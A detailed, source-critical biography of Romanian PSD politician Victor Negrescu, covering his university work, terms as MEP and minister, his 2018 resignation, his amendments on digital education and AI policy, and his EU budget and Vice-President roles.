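# Victor Negrescu: Romanian minister, MEP and European Parliament Vice-President

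## University teacher, first-term MEP and minister, to 2019

Victor Negrescu (born 1985) is a Romanian politician and university lecturer who belongs to the Social Democratic Party (PSD). He represented Romania in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2017, left to become Romania's Minister Delegate for European Affairs, and returned to Parliament in February 2020. He has been one of its 14 Vice-Presidents since July 2024. The European Parliament's *Victor Negrescu* page lists him as a member of the committees on budgets, public health and legal affairs.

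### How members of the European Parliament work

A Member of the European Parliament (MEP) is elected in one country but sits with a political group that spans many. The PSD's members sit with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and the yearly budget. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, amend these proposals and vote on them.

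Most of Parliament's work happens in committees. For each file, the committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's text and leads the negotiations on it. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates amendments. A committee with a lesser interest in the file can send the committee in charge advice, called an opinion, which has its own rapporteur. The differences between these roles matter a good deal, but a biography that credits someone with "working on" a law may be referring to any of them, or only to a handful of amendments.

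Negrescu has also made much use of own-initiative reports and pilot projects. An own-initiative report is a non-binding text in which Parliament asks the Commission and the member states to act. The report on digital education from his second term is one example. A pilot project is a small, time-limited scheme that MEPs can add to the EU budget to test an idea, and the Commission runs it. "Obtaining" a pilot project means persuading colleagues to reserve money for it. This is a real achievement, but the MEP doesn't spend the money or manage the scheme.

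### A university career alongside politics

Negrescu holds an executive MBA and a doctorate in development cooperation, which covers aid and other support for poorer countries. According to GSMA's *Victor Negrescu*, a speaker's biography published by the mobile operators' trade association, he began teaching in 2009 at Dimitrie Cantemir Christian University in Bucharest. Since 2012 he has lectured at the city's National University of Political Studies and Public Administration (SNSPA), where he developed an English-language master's programme, Development, International Cooperation and Humanitarian Aid. He also built up two research centres, the Institute for Global Digital Policies and the Institute for International Cooperation and Development. The biography lists a further teaching post at the University of Saint Louis in Brussels.

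The university's own documents show that the master's programme exists and that both institutes are part of SNSPA, but the claim that Negrescu built them rests on his biography. SNSPA (2026) contains the programme's study plan for 2025 to 2027. Its courses include theories of development, geopolitics, public international law, human rights and the EU's development policies, each with 28 hours of lectures and 28 of seminars. SNSPA's *Mihail Caradaica* (2024), a lecturer's CV, lists his work coordinating activities at both institutes.

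### The first term, 2014 to 2017

Negrescu entered the European Parliament in 2014, aged 28. *Victor Negrescu*, a biography on the website of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, describes him as the youngest Romanian elected that May, as does GSMA's biography. This claim comes from his own side, though nothing contradicts it. He was a full member of the Committee on Budgets and of Parliament's delegation to the joint assembly with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which suited his academic field. ITIF's biography also lists him as a substitute on the committees for legal affairs and constitutional affairs, and other accounts add the committee for industry, research and energy. A substitute can speak and table amendments but votes only when a full member of the same group is away.

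His main work on the Legal Affairs Committee concerned the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU's financial interests. He drafted the committee's opinion. Some accounts overstate his role by calling him Parliament's rapporteur on the office, but the Civil Liberties Committee was in charge of the file. His work as a shadow rapporteur included the right to use a paid film or music subscription while travelling in another EU country, known as the portability of online content, and copyright exceptions that let blind readers obtain books in formats they can use.

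He was shadow rapporteur on 16 reports and nine opinions in three years. He took part in 94% of roll-call votes and sided with his group in 96%, which shows diligence and loyalty but not influence. GSMA's biography ranks him among the five most active Romanian MEPs of 2014 to 2019, but it gives no measure of activity, and he served only three of those five years.

His biographies stress digital policy and pilot projects most. In 2015 he won the digital agenda prize at the MEP Awards, organised by The Parliament Magazine, a Brussels trade publication. GSMA's biography calls him the MEP with the most significant pilot projects and values them at more than €60 million over both his terms. *Victor Negrescu*, on the website of the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes the same claim in nearly the same words but puts the value at more than €80 million. Neither itemises its total, and the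 higher figure may include newer projects. The two texts are so alike that they very likely come from one original, and they should count as one source.

The sums cited for the first term alone are far smaller, at just over €8 million for research and the IT sector and €1 million for a project on access to health care in rural areas. The Commission launched a scheme for digital-skills training in small businesses.

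### What a budget rapporteur does: the Hainaut case

Negrescu's best-documented work on the Budgets Committee concerned the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which pays part of the cost when a member state helps workers who have lost their jobs because of shifts in world trade or a global financial crisis. It funds services such as career guidance, retraining, help with starting a business and allowances. In those years it could spend at most €150 million a year, in 2011 prices. A government applies, the Commission checks the application, and Parliament and the Council must both agree before the fund pays. The European Parliament's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* file on a Belgian case includes a report Negrescu drafted, covering €1,591,486 for former steelworkers.

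On 17 December 2015 Belgium applied again, this time for workers in Hainaut, a province with 14.5% unemployment. According to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's procedures, Caterpillar had announced mass redundancies at its Gosselies plant in February 2013. An earlier application covered most of the 1,399 workers there, leaving 169. Carwall, which supplied Caterpillar with cabs, lost orders and shrank. Doosan closed its excavator plant at Frameries and began supplying the European market from South Korea. The new application covered 488 redundancies over nine months, below the fund's normal threshold of 500, so Belgium relied on a clause that allows exceptions.

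The sums were simple. Belgium's package cost €3,040,069, and the fund would cover 60% of it:

0.60 × €3,040,069 ≈ €1,824,041

Belgium had to provide the remaining €1.2 million or so. It also opened the package to 300 people under 25 who were not in work, education or training. The EU's share came to roughly €2,315 for each of the 788 expected participants. The Belgian authorities had started the services on 1 January 2015, almost a year before they applied, so much of the EU's money would reimburse them for help already under way.

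The Commission had 12 weeks to assess the completed application and finished on 4 May 2016, one day before the deadline. Negrescu then drafted Parliament's resolution. Patricija Šulin, of the centre-right European People's Party, was the shadow rapporteur, and MEPs tabled 27 amendments. On 15 June the committee backed his draft by 24 votes to 3, according to the European Parliament's *Budgets MEPs back €1.8 million aid for redundant workers in Belgium* (2016). On 23 June the full Parliament approved the resolution by 534 votes to 45, with 7 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs approve EU aid for 488 redundant construction machinery workers in Belgium* (2016). The Council also agreed, and the decision applied from 6 July.

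The rapporteur did not change the amount of aid, which is €1,824,041 in the Commission's proposal, the committee's report and the final decision. MEPs could change the accompanying text. In separate amendments, they asked the Commission to report on what the earlier aid had done for Caterpillar's workers and called for young people's access to the fund to continue after 2017. The adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Mobilisation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2016), includes both requests but not an amendment in which MEPs accused the Union of only making dumping worse.

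In the resolution, Parliament also repeated its call for solid data on how many people the fund gets back into work and on the quality of their jobs. It continued to approve payments while asking for this basic evidence that the fund worked. By then, the fund had received 14 applications from the machinery sector alone.

### Minister Delegate for European Affairs

Negrescu gave up his seat on 29 June 2017 to become Minister Delegate for EU affairs in Mihai Tudose's government, and he kept the post under Viorica Dăncilă, who became prime minister in January 2018. A Minister Delegate in Romania sits in the cabinet but runs one field within a larger ministry, in his case the Foreign Ministry. He represented Romania in the General Affairs Council, where national ministers for Europe coordinate the Council's work and prepare EU leaders' summits. At 33 he was still the youngest member of the cabinet,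 according to Emerging Europe's *Romanian EU affairs minister resigns*.

His largest task was to prepare Romania's presidency of the Council, which rotates among member states every six months. The government that holds it chairs most meetings of ministers and of the officials who prepare their decisions, draws up the agendas, looks for compromises and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf. Romania had joined the EU in 2007 and had never held the presidency. Its term would begin on 1 January 2019 and include a European election and, it was then expected, the United Kingdom's departure.

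Much of the preparation involved staff and logistics. Under Negrescu the government began training more than 1,500 civil servants for the presidency. In March 2018 he expected some 250 meetings in Romania and 1,400 in Brussels. Romania Insider's *EU affairs minister resigns two months before RO takes EU Council presidency* (2018) links to an estimate of €60 million to €80 million for the whole exercise. Political preparation moved more slowly because presidencies work in groups of three that share an 18-month programme, and Romania had to agree its themes with Finland and Croatia. By the time Negrescu left, the government had settled on a slogan and a first version of its priorities.

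Early on, at a debate on EU trade policy, he said citizens were the presidency's priority and called for more integration, unity and solidarity in Europe, according to the Romanian news site Stiripesurse.

Negrescu also helped to define the government's Brexit strategy, met Romanians living in the United Kingdom and argued that they should keep their existing rights. Romania supports Moldova's ambition to join the EU, and in June 2018 he co-chaired a session of the two countries' intergovernmental commission on European integration.

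### The resignation

While Negrescu was preparing the presidency, his party was in open dispute with the institutions he had to work with. The PSD-led coalition was changing Romania's judicial and criminal laws, and critics in Romania and abroad said the changes threatened judicial independence and the fight against corruption. The News International reported that 12 western countries had warned in June 2018 that some of the reforms could hamper international law enforcement cooperation. Romania's Constitutional Court rejected about 60 of the amendments to criminal law. In October the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, said she was concerned that domestic troubles might affect the presidency. The European Parliament was due to adopt a critical resolution on 13 November, the same day the Commission was due to publish a progress report on Romanian justice.

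Negrescu resigned four days before that, on Friday 9 November. The cabinet discussed the country's readiness for the presidency that day. Luca's *Romania*, a report for Eurasia Review, cites anonymous government sources who said he resigned after a very tense meeting. The prime minister issued an order the same day moving his responsibilities in the General Affairs Council to another official, and his own department announced the change on Facebook, Stiripesurse reported. On Saturday two ministers, Rovana Plumb and Eugen Teodorovici, confirmed to the media that he had resigned. Teodorovici, the finance minister, called the resignation a sign of political immaturity.

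Negrescu himself was much less clear. On Sunday he wrote on Facebook that the preparations were on schedule and that he had left everything ready for the next working week. He complained that a colleague in the party and government had attacked him in the media within minutes of a rumour. He offered to work on the presidency as a volunteer. According to SeeNews, he also wrote that he did not know what was happening and was ready for a new week at work. The government confirmed the resignation on Monday and gave no reasons.

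The evidence does not settle whether Negrescu resigned by choice or the prime minister forced him out. He said he was ready for work on Monday, which someone who has just resigned voluntarily does not usually say, and the order removing his main European function looks like an effective dismissal. But the order could equally have followed a resignation earlier that day, and Negrescu did not later dispute that he had resigned. A week later he explained that he had needed all the means to do the job properly, in keeping with professional standards and with European values as he understood them. He added that Romania was ready for the presidency. His explanation implies that someone had withheld the means, but does not name anyone.

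Press accounts of the conflict are more specific, but two of them rely on the same Romanian news site, HotNews. Beswick (2018), in *Romania's EU Affairs Minister Victor Negrescu resigns*, cites it for the report that PSD leaders had reproached Negrescu for failing to "soften" Brussels. The News International's version, also from HotNews, is that he had not won Brussels over to the judicial reforms. Emerging Europe reported a widespread belief that leading members of the coalition thought him too soft on Brussels.

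The best evidence comes from Plumb, a minister who said on the record that party members were dissatisfied with Negrescu's efforts to build good relations with the Commission (Associated Press, 2018). The same report describes Negrescu as a moderate within the PSD. Both details suggest that the quarrel was over the rule-of-law dispute rather than the logistics of the presidency. If so, the complaint was harsh, because the Commission objected to the content of the government's laws, and it is hard to see what a minister without control over those laws could have offered it.

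Romania's president, Klaus Iohannis, used the episode to declare the country "totally unprepared" for the EU presidency, according to ANSA's *Romanian leader says country not ready for EU presidency* (2018). Liviu Dragnea, the PSD's leader, called the remarks a major disservice. Iohannis's verdict should be given less weight because he was a political opponent of the government, but his narrower point, that nobody could tell who was responsible for the presidency, was fair that weekend.

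The PSD soon put forward George Ciamba, a state secretary at the Foreign Ministry (Romania Insider, *State secretary tipped as Romania’s EU Affairs minister*, 2018). Ciamba, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Turkey and Greece, took over the post, and Romania assumed the presidency on schedule.

### The 2019 election and a seat that did not yet exist

Negrescu returned to SNSPA, where he served as vice-rector in 2019. According to GSMA's biography, he coordinated projects to raise the university's European profile. One of these was CIVICA, an alliance of European social-science universities that SNSPA helped form. Stiripesurse's *SNSPA vice-rector to CEISAL congress* covers his speech at the opening of a congress on Latin American studies in Bucharest, where he called for closer ties between the EU and Latin America.

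Negrescu remained with the PSD and in May 2019 stood for the European Parliament on its list, which Plumb headed. Necula (2019), in *PSD's Negrescu*, reported on a press conference Negrescu gave in Alba Iulia five days before the vote. Negrescu argued that the EU's long-term budget would be the central issue of the next term, and that Romania should negotiate for additional funds and simpler rules for accessing them. He said this required people who knew the budget in detail, and reminded his audience that he had sat on the Budgets Committee.

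The result left him just short, at least for the time being. Romania shares out its seats by the D'Hondt method: officials divide each party's vote by one, two, three and so on, and the seats go to the highest results. The PSD's 22.5% of the vote earned it eight of the 32 seats that Romania could fill at once, and Negrescu was ninth on the list. But EU leaders had already agreed that some of the United Kingdom's seats would pass to other countries after Brexit, and one of these was for Romania. For this thirty-third seat, the three leading parties compared as follows:

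| Party | Share of vote | Divisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD | 22.50% | 9 | 2.50 |
| USR-PLUS alliance | 22.36% | 9 | 2.48 |
| National Liberal Party | 27.00% | 11 | 2.45 |

The PSD narrowly won the seat, but Negrescu could not take it until the United Kingdom left the European Union, which it did on 31 January 2020 after several postponements. He took his seat the next day, 1 February. Accounts that date his return to Parliament to 2019 refer to the correct election, but his mandate began more than half a year later.

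## Return to Parliament: digital education, early AI amendments and budgets, 2020 to 2024

Negrescu joined the Committee on Culture and Education in February 2020. About six weeks after he took his seat in Parliament, schools across Europe began to close because of the pandemic, which gave one of Parliament's quieter committees an urgent subject. He was a vice-chair of the committee from 31 August 2020 until July 2024. He also sat on the Budgets Committee, as in his first term, and on the Constitutional Affairs Committee.

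In November 2023 he also became one of Parliament's five Quaestors, the MEPs who handle administrative and financial matters that directly concern members. The role has little to do with legislation. Quaestors attend meetings of the Bureau, which runs Parliament's administration, but cannot vote there. The role introduced Negrescu to the Bureau, which he joined as a Vice-President eight months later.

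### The digital education report

His main work of the term was an own-initiative report on digital education. The Commission had published its first Digital Education Action Plan, with 11 actions, in January 2018 and was preparing a second. Negrescu became rapporteur for Parliament's report on what the second plan should contain.

The European Parliament's *Working document on Shaping digital education policy*, dated 31 August 2020, sets out Negrescu's starting position. Committees do not vote on working documents, so this one is a better guide to his own views than the resolution that followed. He argued that the Commission had built its first plan as much around the available money and tools as around what schools needed, and that the result was a loose collection of actions. He wanted a strategy with measurable targets, a budget for each part and a clear statement of who would deliver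 what.

He also identified what had gone wrong in the spring. He pointed out that emailing worksheets to children is not the same as teaching them online. Many teachers had never been trained in digital teaching, and some parents could not help because they lacked the language or basic skills. Even in wealthy countries, some homes had no usable computer.

Negrescu wrote that close to a million Romanian children, 32% of pupils, had no access to education for several months. The survey he cited dates from April 2020, only weeks after Romanian schools closed, so it cannot show what happened over several months. The European Parliament's resolution *Shaping digital education policy* (2021) also gives a figure of 32%, but for the share of pupils in "some Member States" who lacked the internet and digital tools during the lockdown, and its footnote refers to a different study. The match may be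 a coincidence, but the resolution's figure looks like the Romanian one with the country's name left out.

The rest of the diagnosis is better supported. According to the resolution, 42% of Europeans lacked basic digital skills. About 82% of people aged 16 to 24 had them, compared with 35% of those aged 55 to 74. In rural areas, 10% of households had no access to a fixed internet line and a further 41% had no broadband coverage. Before the pandemic, only 39% of the EU's teachers considered themselves at least well prepared to teach with digital technology.

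The EU's target was for 70% of people aged 16 to 74 to have basic digital skills by 2025. Parliament noted that this required a gain of two percentage points a year, when the gain between 2015 and 2019 had been 0.75. If 58% of people had the skills, the EU was 12 points short, and at the old pace closing the gap would take:

12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 years

Parliament made requests to both the Commission and the member states. It asked the Commission for a timetable with benchmarks and milestones, and for a forum where MEPs, governments and education providers could follow the plan's progress. It also wanted a study of how parents manage their children's online lives, and a shared platform for university courses from across Europe. It criticised the Commission for leaving low-skilled adults and older people out of the plan. Only 4.3% of low-skilled adults had taken part in any adult learning in 2018.

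Parliament wanted governments to treat broadband as a public good, pay for teacher training and protect schools from dependence on a single software supplier. It insisted that digital tools should complement classroom teaching and never be used to save money.

Two of the resolution's 46 paragraphs of requests deal with AI. In one, Parliament called for funding to give remote schools better access to new technologies, including AI. In the other, it called for education initiatives that make full use of AI and robotics, under an "ethical and human-centric approach". It said AI could ease the workload of staff, make lessons more engaging and adapt teaching to each pupil, but cited no evidence for these claims. It also expressed concern about the lack of AI degree programmes in the EU and asked for more public investment.

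In his working document, Negrescu wanted schools to teach the skills needed to create and use AI "from an early stage", but the resolution omits this demand. It also does not mention pupils using AI to write their homework, understandably, since it predates ChatGPT by 20 months.

MEPs tabled 459 amendments to the report and to other committees' opinions on it, and five other political groups appointed shadow rapporteurs. On 25 March 2021 Parliament adopted the resolution by 639 votes to 24, with 25 abstentions, according to Parltrack. Negrescu deserves some credit for drafting a text that nearly everyone could support, although majorities of this size are easier to win for a non-binding resolution.

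### Why the report could not bind anyone

The report was only a request, so the Commission could decline it. Even if the Commission had agreed with every paragraph, it could not have turned them all into law. Articles 165 and 166 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union let the EU support and supplement member states' work in education and vocational training, but rule out harmonising their laws. National governments decide what schools teach and how to organise their school systems. The EU can offer money, guidelines, networks and recommendations.

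Negrescu knew this, and his working document acknowledges it. It helps to explain why he put so much weight on targets and funding.

Some of what Negrescu asked for happened, but it is hard to trace much of it to him. In August 2020 he asked for the new digital education plan to follow the EU's seven-year budget, and the plan the Commission published on 30 September ran from 2021 to 2027. The Commission had probably already settled those dates, since a month is very little time to change a strategy. It had also promised a European Digital Education Hub, a network for sharing practice between countries, before Parliament welcomed the idea. The hub opened in 2022.

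The Council recommendation on digital education is a better test, because Parliament asked the Commission for something it did not intend to do. The Commission had planned a recommendation on the conditions that make digital education work, and MEPs urged it to bring the draft forward to 2021. The Commission did not publish its proposal until April 2023, and the Council adopted the recommendation that November.

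### The campaign for 10% and 2%

If the EU cannot tell governments what to do in schools, it can still attach conditions to its money. In 2020 there was suddenly a great deal of it. The Recovery and Resilience Facility was to provide €672.5 billion in grants and loans, in 2018 prices, to governments that submitted national recovery plans. Negrescu campaigned for 10% of it to go to education and 2% to culture. On the full amount, this would have come to:

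- Education: 0.10 × €672.5 billion ≈ €67 billion
- Culture: 0.02 × €672.5 billion ≈ €13 billion

Parliament as a whole also called for the 2% in a September 2020 resolution on cultural recovery. In his August 2020 working document, Negrescu had proposed a 10% budget target for education.

Neither share is in the final regulation, which Parliament and the Council signed on 12 February 2021. It requires each national plan to allocate at least 37% to climate and 20% to the digital transition. Education and skills belong to one of the six policy areas that the facility covers, but the regulation sets no minimum for them.

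The digital education resolution, adopted six weeks later, reflects this defeat. In it, Parliament only "encourages" member states to devote at least 10% of the money to education, since the regulation did not require them to, and gives no figure for culture. Parliament also pointed governments to the 20% digital share, which they could use for school equipment and connections. This was sensible advice because that share was binding and schools could compete for it.

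Negrescu helped make it Parliament's stated position that 10% of the recovery fund should go to education, but he did not secure that share, or 2% for culture. Governments could still spend 10% on education if they chose, though a plan that did so would not by itself show that his campaign was the reason.

### Fifty-three amendments on AI

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on how the EU might regulate AI, and Parliament began to prepare its own positions. Negrescu tabled amendments to four of them: nine on intellectual property and 11 on ethics in April 2020, 19 on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector that October, and 14 on AI in the single market in February 2021.

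On three of these files, all except the one on education and culture, the Culture Committee only gave an opinion. For an amendment proposed there to succeed, the Culture Committee had to accept it, the committee in charge then had to include it in its own report, and the full Parliament had to keep it.

The total of 53 amendments also makes his contribution look more varied than it was, because he reused some passages with small changes. His paragraph on equal access to AI appears in both the intellectual property and the ethics files, and his call for AI training for teachers appears in both later files. This is not improper, since an MEP who wants something will ask for it wherever possible.

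Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2020/2015(INI)*, the intellectual property set, contains his main demands in their plainest form. He asked for:

- an EU strategy for AI education, to update school systems and equip teachers and pupils
- AI curricula that give pupils and students the knowledge they will need for future jobs
- open and equal access to AI across the EU, with special support for disadvantaged people and people with disabilities
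- new liability law, the same in every member state, for copyright violations, accidents and damage caused by AI
- compulsory privacy audits of AI technologies

The last of these is the most striking but the least developed. Negrescu gave it one clause and did not say who would carry out the audits, what standard they would apply or what would happen to a system that failed.

The same set of amendments contains the statement that in the long term AI "may surpass human intellectual capacity". This sentence almost certainly comes from the draft opinion by Sabine Verheyen, the German Christian Democrat who was the committee's rapporteur, rather than from Negrescu. Parltrack prints each amendment as a continuous paragraph, so a reader cannot always tell the MEP's changes from the draft. But Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Irena JOVEVA related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that Joveva, a Slovenian liberal,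 tabled an amendment to the same paragraph with the same sentence in it, as did at least one other member. Comparison of the versions suggests that Negrescu added only four words to the paragraph, "and accessible to everyone", after the statement that AI's benefits should be widely shared.

### What survived

On 1 September 2020, the Culture Committee adopted its opinion on intellectual property rights and artificial intelligence by 28 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Negrescu voted in favour. The opinion's Slovenian version, the European Parliament's *o pravicah intelektualne lastnine pri razvoju tehnologije umetne inteligence* (2020), includes four of his nine amendments almost word for word. The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The resolution's Dutch version, the European Parliament's *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten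 bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020), keeps hardly anything from his amendments.

| Negrescu's demand | Culture Committee's opinion | Parliament's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| EU strategy for AI education | No | No |
| AI curricula | Yes | No |
| AI openly available for education and research | Yes | Yes |
| Equal access across the EU | Yes | No |
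| Harmonised liability law | No | No |
| Compulsory privacy audits | Yes | No |

The surviving line is that AI should be openly available for education and research. This principle is reasonable but much weaker than a compulsory audit.

Liability does not appear in the table's last column, but Parliament adopted a separate resolution on it in the same month, as EP Think Tank's *What is the European Parliament's position on artificial intelligence* (2020) explains. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it. But in 2024 the EU revised its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI, which meets part of what Negrescu had asked for.

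Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020) shows him repeating the call for an EU strategy and asking for ethical guidelines for education. He wanted teachers and pupils to learn about the ethics of AI as well as its uses. He also asked for universities, trade unions, employers and youth organisations to help draft the rules, and for transparency about the algorithms used in sport. Parliament adopted its resolution on AI ethics on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and asked the Commission for a comprehensive legal framework, particularly for high-risk technologies (European Parliament, 2020).

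He did much better when his own committee was in charge. Several proposals in Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2020/2017(INI)* (2020) appear in the committee's final text, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021), which Verheyen drafted. They include a pan-European university and research network on AI in education, AI training for teachers in all fields, a demand that the Commission make culture a priority in AI policy, and a request to combine special curricula for AI developers with AI in ordinary classes. The committee also wanted people to acquire the necessary skills "from an early age", a point that had dropped out of his own resolution on digital education.

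The committee adopted other proposals in a weaker form. Negrescu had asked for an AI and robotics initiative in education, but the committee only asked the Commission to deal with such initiatives in its forthcoming AI law. His most original proposal was probably a right for users of video platforms to be "invisible to the AI algorithm", free of charge and whether or not they had registered. The committee instead supported a right to opt out of recommended and personalised services. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, now requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation system that does not rely on profiling.

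He supported AI in schools but wanted safeguards. In his edits to this file, he wanted the committee to weigh the risks of AI "without harming its potential", and to protect privacy while making effective use of data. The final report includes versions of both phrases. Parliament adopted the resolution by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions, according to Parltrack.

Negrescu's single-market amendments mostly return to the same themes. Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2020/2216(INI)* (2021) adds a call to raise AI literacy, which would matter later. He also insisted that people must take part in filtering disinformation, because AI systems could miss humour and irony and remove legitimate content.

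### His demands and the AI Act

The 2024 AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding who gains admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits a person, and watching for cheating in tests. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons.

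The committee's report of 19 April 2021 called for education to be treated as a high-risk use of AI, but none of Negrescu's 19 amendments to it did, so the demand should not be credited to him. The committee was not entirely consistent on the point. In one paragraph it told the Commission to include education among the high-risk uses, and in another it asked the Commission to assess whether to do so. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act two days after the date of the report, with education already on the high-risk list, so the report came too late to have put it there.

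Of Negrescu's demands, the Act comes closest to meeting those on AI literacy and checks. As adopted, it requires companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems to take measures so that their staff understand those systems well enough, which covers a school's employees but not its pupils. The provider of a high-risk AI system for education must assess whether it meets the rules before selling it, but can do so without an outside inspector. This is much weaker than a compulsory independent audit, although Negrescu never specified that the privacy audits he wanted should be independent.

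His other education demands have no counterpart in the Act. It regulates products and their use in the single market, where the EU has strong powers. Education ministries are responsible for curricula and national teacher training programmes, and Articles 165 and 166 limit the EU's powers in this area.

### Budget work

Negrescu was the S&D group's lead negotiator on the EU budget for 2022, which was binding on the Commission. His was a shadow role, because Karlo Ressler, a Croatian member of the European People's Party, was the general rapporteur for the Commission's part of the budget, by far the largest. The final budget came to €169.5 billion in commitments, the new spending the EU could promise that year.

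The work suited his other interests because MEPs can also use the budget to add pilot projects. In the digital education resolution, Parliament praised a new pilot project that would bring educational tools to communities with poor internet connections, and asked the Commission to turn successful pilots into permanent programmes. Negrescu had made the same argument in his working document.

He continued to work on budget files, as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur, up to the guidelines for the 2025 budget. Parliament adopts such guidelines each spring to tell the Commission what it wants in the next year's budget before the Commission drafts it. They are not binding, but the Commission will need Parliament's votes in the autumn.

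## Vice-President and budget rapporteur, since July 2024

Negrescu was already Parliament's general rapporteur for the 2025 budget when MEPs elected him one of their 14 Vice-Presidents on 16 July 2024, at the start of the new term. The vice-presidency gave him a wide portfolio, but the budget role gave him more say over what the EU does.

### Election and term of office

A political group or one-twentieth of all MEPs can nominate a candidate for Vice-President. MEPs vote in secret, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. If fewer than 14 candidates reach that threshold, MEPs vote again to fill the remaining seats, and in a third round a simple majority is enough. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Bureau elected* (2024), MEPs cast 665 valid votes in the first round, so the threshold was 333. Negrescu received 394, the sixth-highest result among 17 candidates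 and the third-highest among the five Social Democrats, all of whom won seats.

The political groups try to share out the posts roughly according to their size, so the election was less competitive than it looks from the numbers. An S&D candidate's main hurdle is usually winning the group's nomination. Only three candidates failed to win a post, all from two far-right groups.

Vice-Presidents chair plenary debates when the President does not. They also represent Parliament at ceremonies and vote in the Bureau, which drafts Parliament's own budget and decides on its staff and organisation. Vice-Presidents have no extra vote on legislation.

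Negrescu's two-and-a-half-year term ends in January 2027, when MEPs will elect a new Bureau. He was still in office on 19 November 2026, when Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reported his views on the EU's alliances. He does not yet seem to have announced publicly whether he will stand again. He is now the only Romanian Vice-President. The other, Nicolae Ștefănuță, stepped down to co-chair the Greens, and MEPs elected Tilly Metz of Luxembourg to serve the rest of his term (The Brussels Times, *Greens MEP secures vice-president role with majority in EU Parliament*, 2026).

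### The portfolio

The President, Roberta Metsola, gives each Vice-President a set of responsibilities. The European Parliament's page on Negrescu lists these as his:

- policies on transparency and the fight against corruption
- the Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions
- the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)
- Parliament's library services
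- the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, through which the EU institutions study long-term trends together

He also stands in for Metsola in relations with Moldova, trade unions and employers, the European Court of Justice, and bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization. He already knew Moldova from his time as a minister. Attending and speaking on Parliament's behalf gives him some diplomatic influence but no power to set policy. He also cannot change the rules of the Transparency Register alone, because Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it jointly.

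### STOA and artificial intelligence

STOA is a panel of MEPs that commissions studies from outside researchers and holds workshops on new technologies. In the previous term, its work contributed to Parliament's discussions on the AI Act, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence* (2024). The panel can inform the MEPs who negotiate laws but cannot propose or amend legislation itself.

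As the Vice-President responsible for STOA, Negrescu sits on its panel and helps the chair and two vice-chairs prepare its meetings. He connects STOA to Parliament's Bureau and has a say in its programme, but he does not run it. Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, has chaired the panel since the previous term.

His documented acts on the STOA panel are mostly ceremonial. At its first meeting of the term, on 24 October 2024, he spoke about the value of independent expert advice to MEPs, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024). He also wrote the foreword to STOA's annual report for 2024. ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025) shows that the panel also covers topics as varied as textiles, alternative proteins, mental privacy and fishing technologies.

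Negrescu is responsible for the STOA panel, but this is not evidence that he has worked on AI policy. There is no documented case of him starting or steering a STOA study on AI. Lina Gálvez, the panel's first vice-chair, opened its April 2025 workshop on generative AI in science (García Higuera, 2025).

### Committees and the education intergroup

Negrescu has full seats on the budgets, legal affairs and public health committees, and the S&D Group's page lists him as a substitute on the environment committee. He left the Committee on Culture and Education in July 2024, but some biographies are out of date. GSMA's, for example, still lists him as the committee's vice-chair.

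He has stayed involved in education through an intergroup on education and skills. An intergroup is an informal club of MEPs from several political groups who share an interest. It can hold meetings, invite outside organisations and help MEPs coordinate amendments, but not table legislation or speak for Parliament, so leading one carries much less power than vice-chairing a committee.

Negrescu chairs the intergroup, which is Parliament's first on the subject, according to a European Cancer Organisation biography updated in June 2026. Intergroups often have several co-chairs, and the biography does not make clear whether he shares the post.

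### The 2025 budget

Parliament's guidelines for the 2025 budget date from March 2024, before the election. Negrescu argued at the time that the EU had neglected the social side of its spending for too long, according to *EU budget 2025* (2024), a briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS). That autumn he led Parliament's negotiators in the harder stage, the talks with the member states.

On 13 September the Council proposed cutting €1.52 billion from the Commission's draft budget of roughly €200 billion. Euronews (2024) reported a planned cut of €295 million to the student exchange programme Erasmus+, and the Council also wanted to take about €400 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. According to the European Parliament's *2025 general budget*, the Council doubted that some programmes could spend their increases in time. It also wanted to leave room in the budget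 for interest payments.

Interest on the money the EU had borrowed for its pandemic recovery fund came to about twice the original forecast for 2025, an extra cost of €2,283.2 million. Parliament insisted on using a mechanism that EU governments had agreed earlier in 2024 to protect spending programmes from such costs. Under the final deal, unused room in the budget and a reserve for unforeseen needs covered half of the extra cost. Money that the EU had promised to projects since 2021 but never spent covered the other half.

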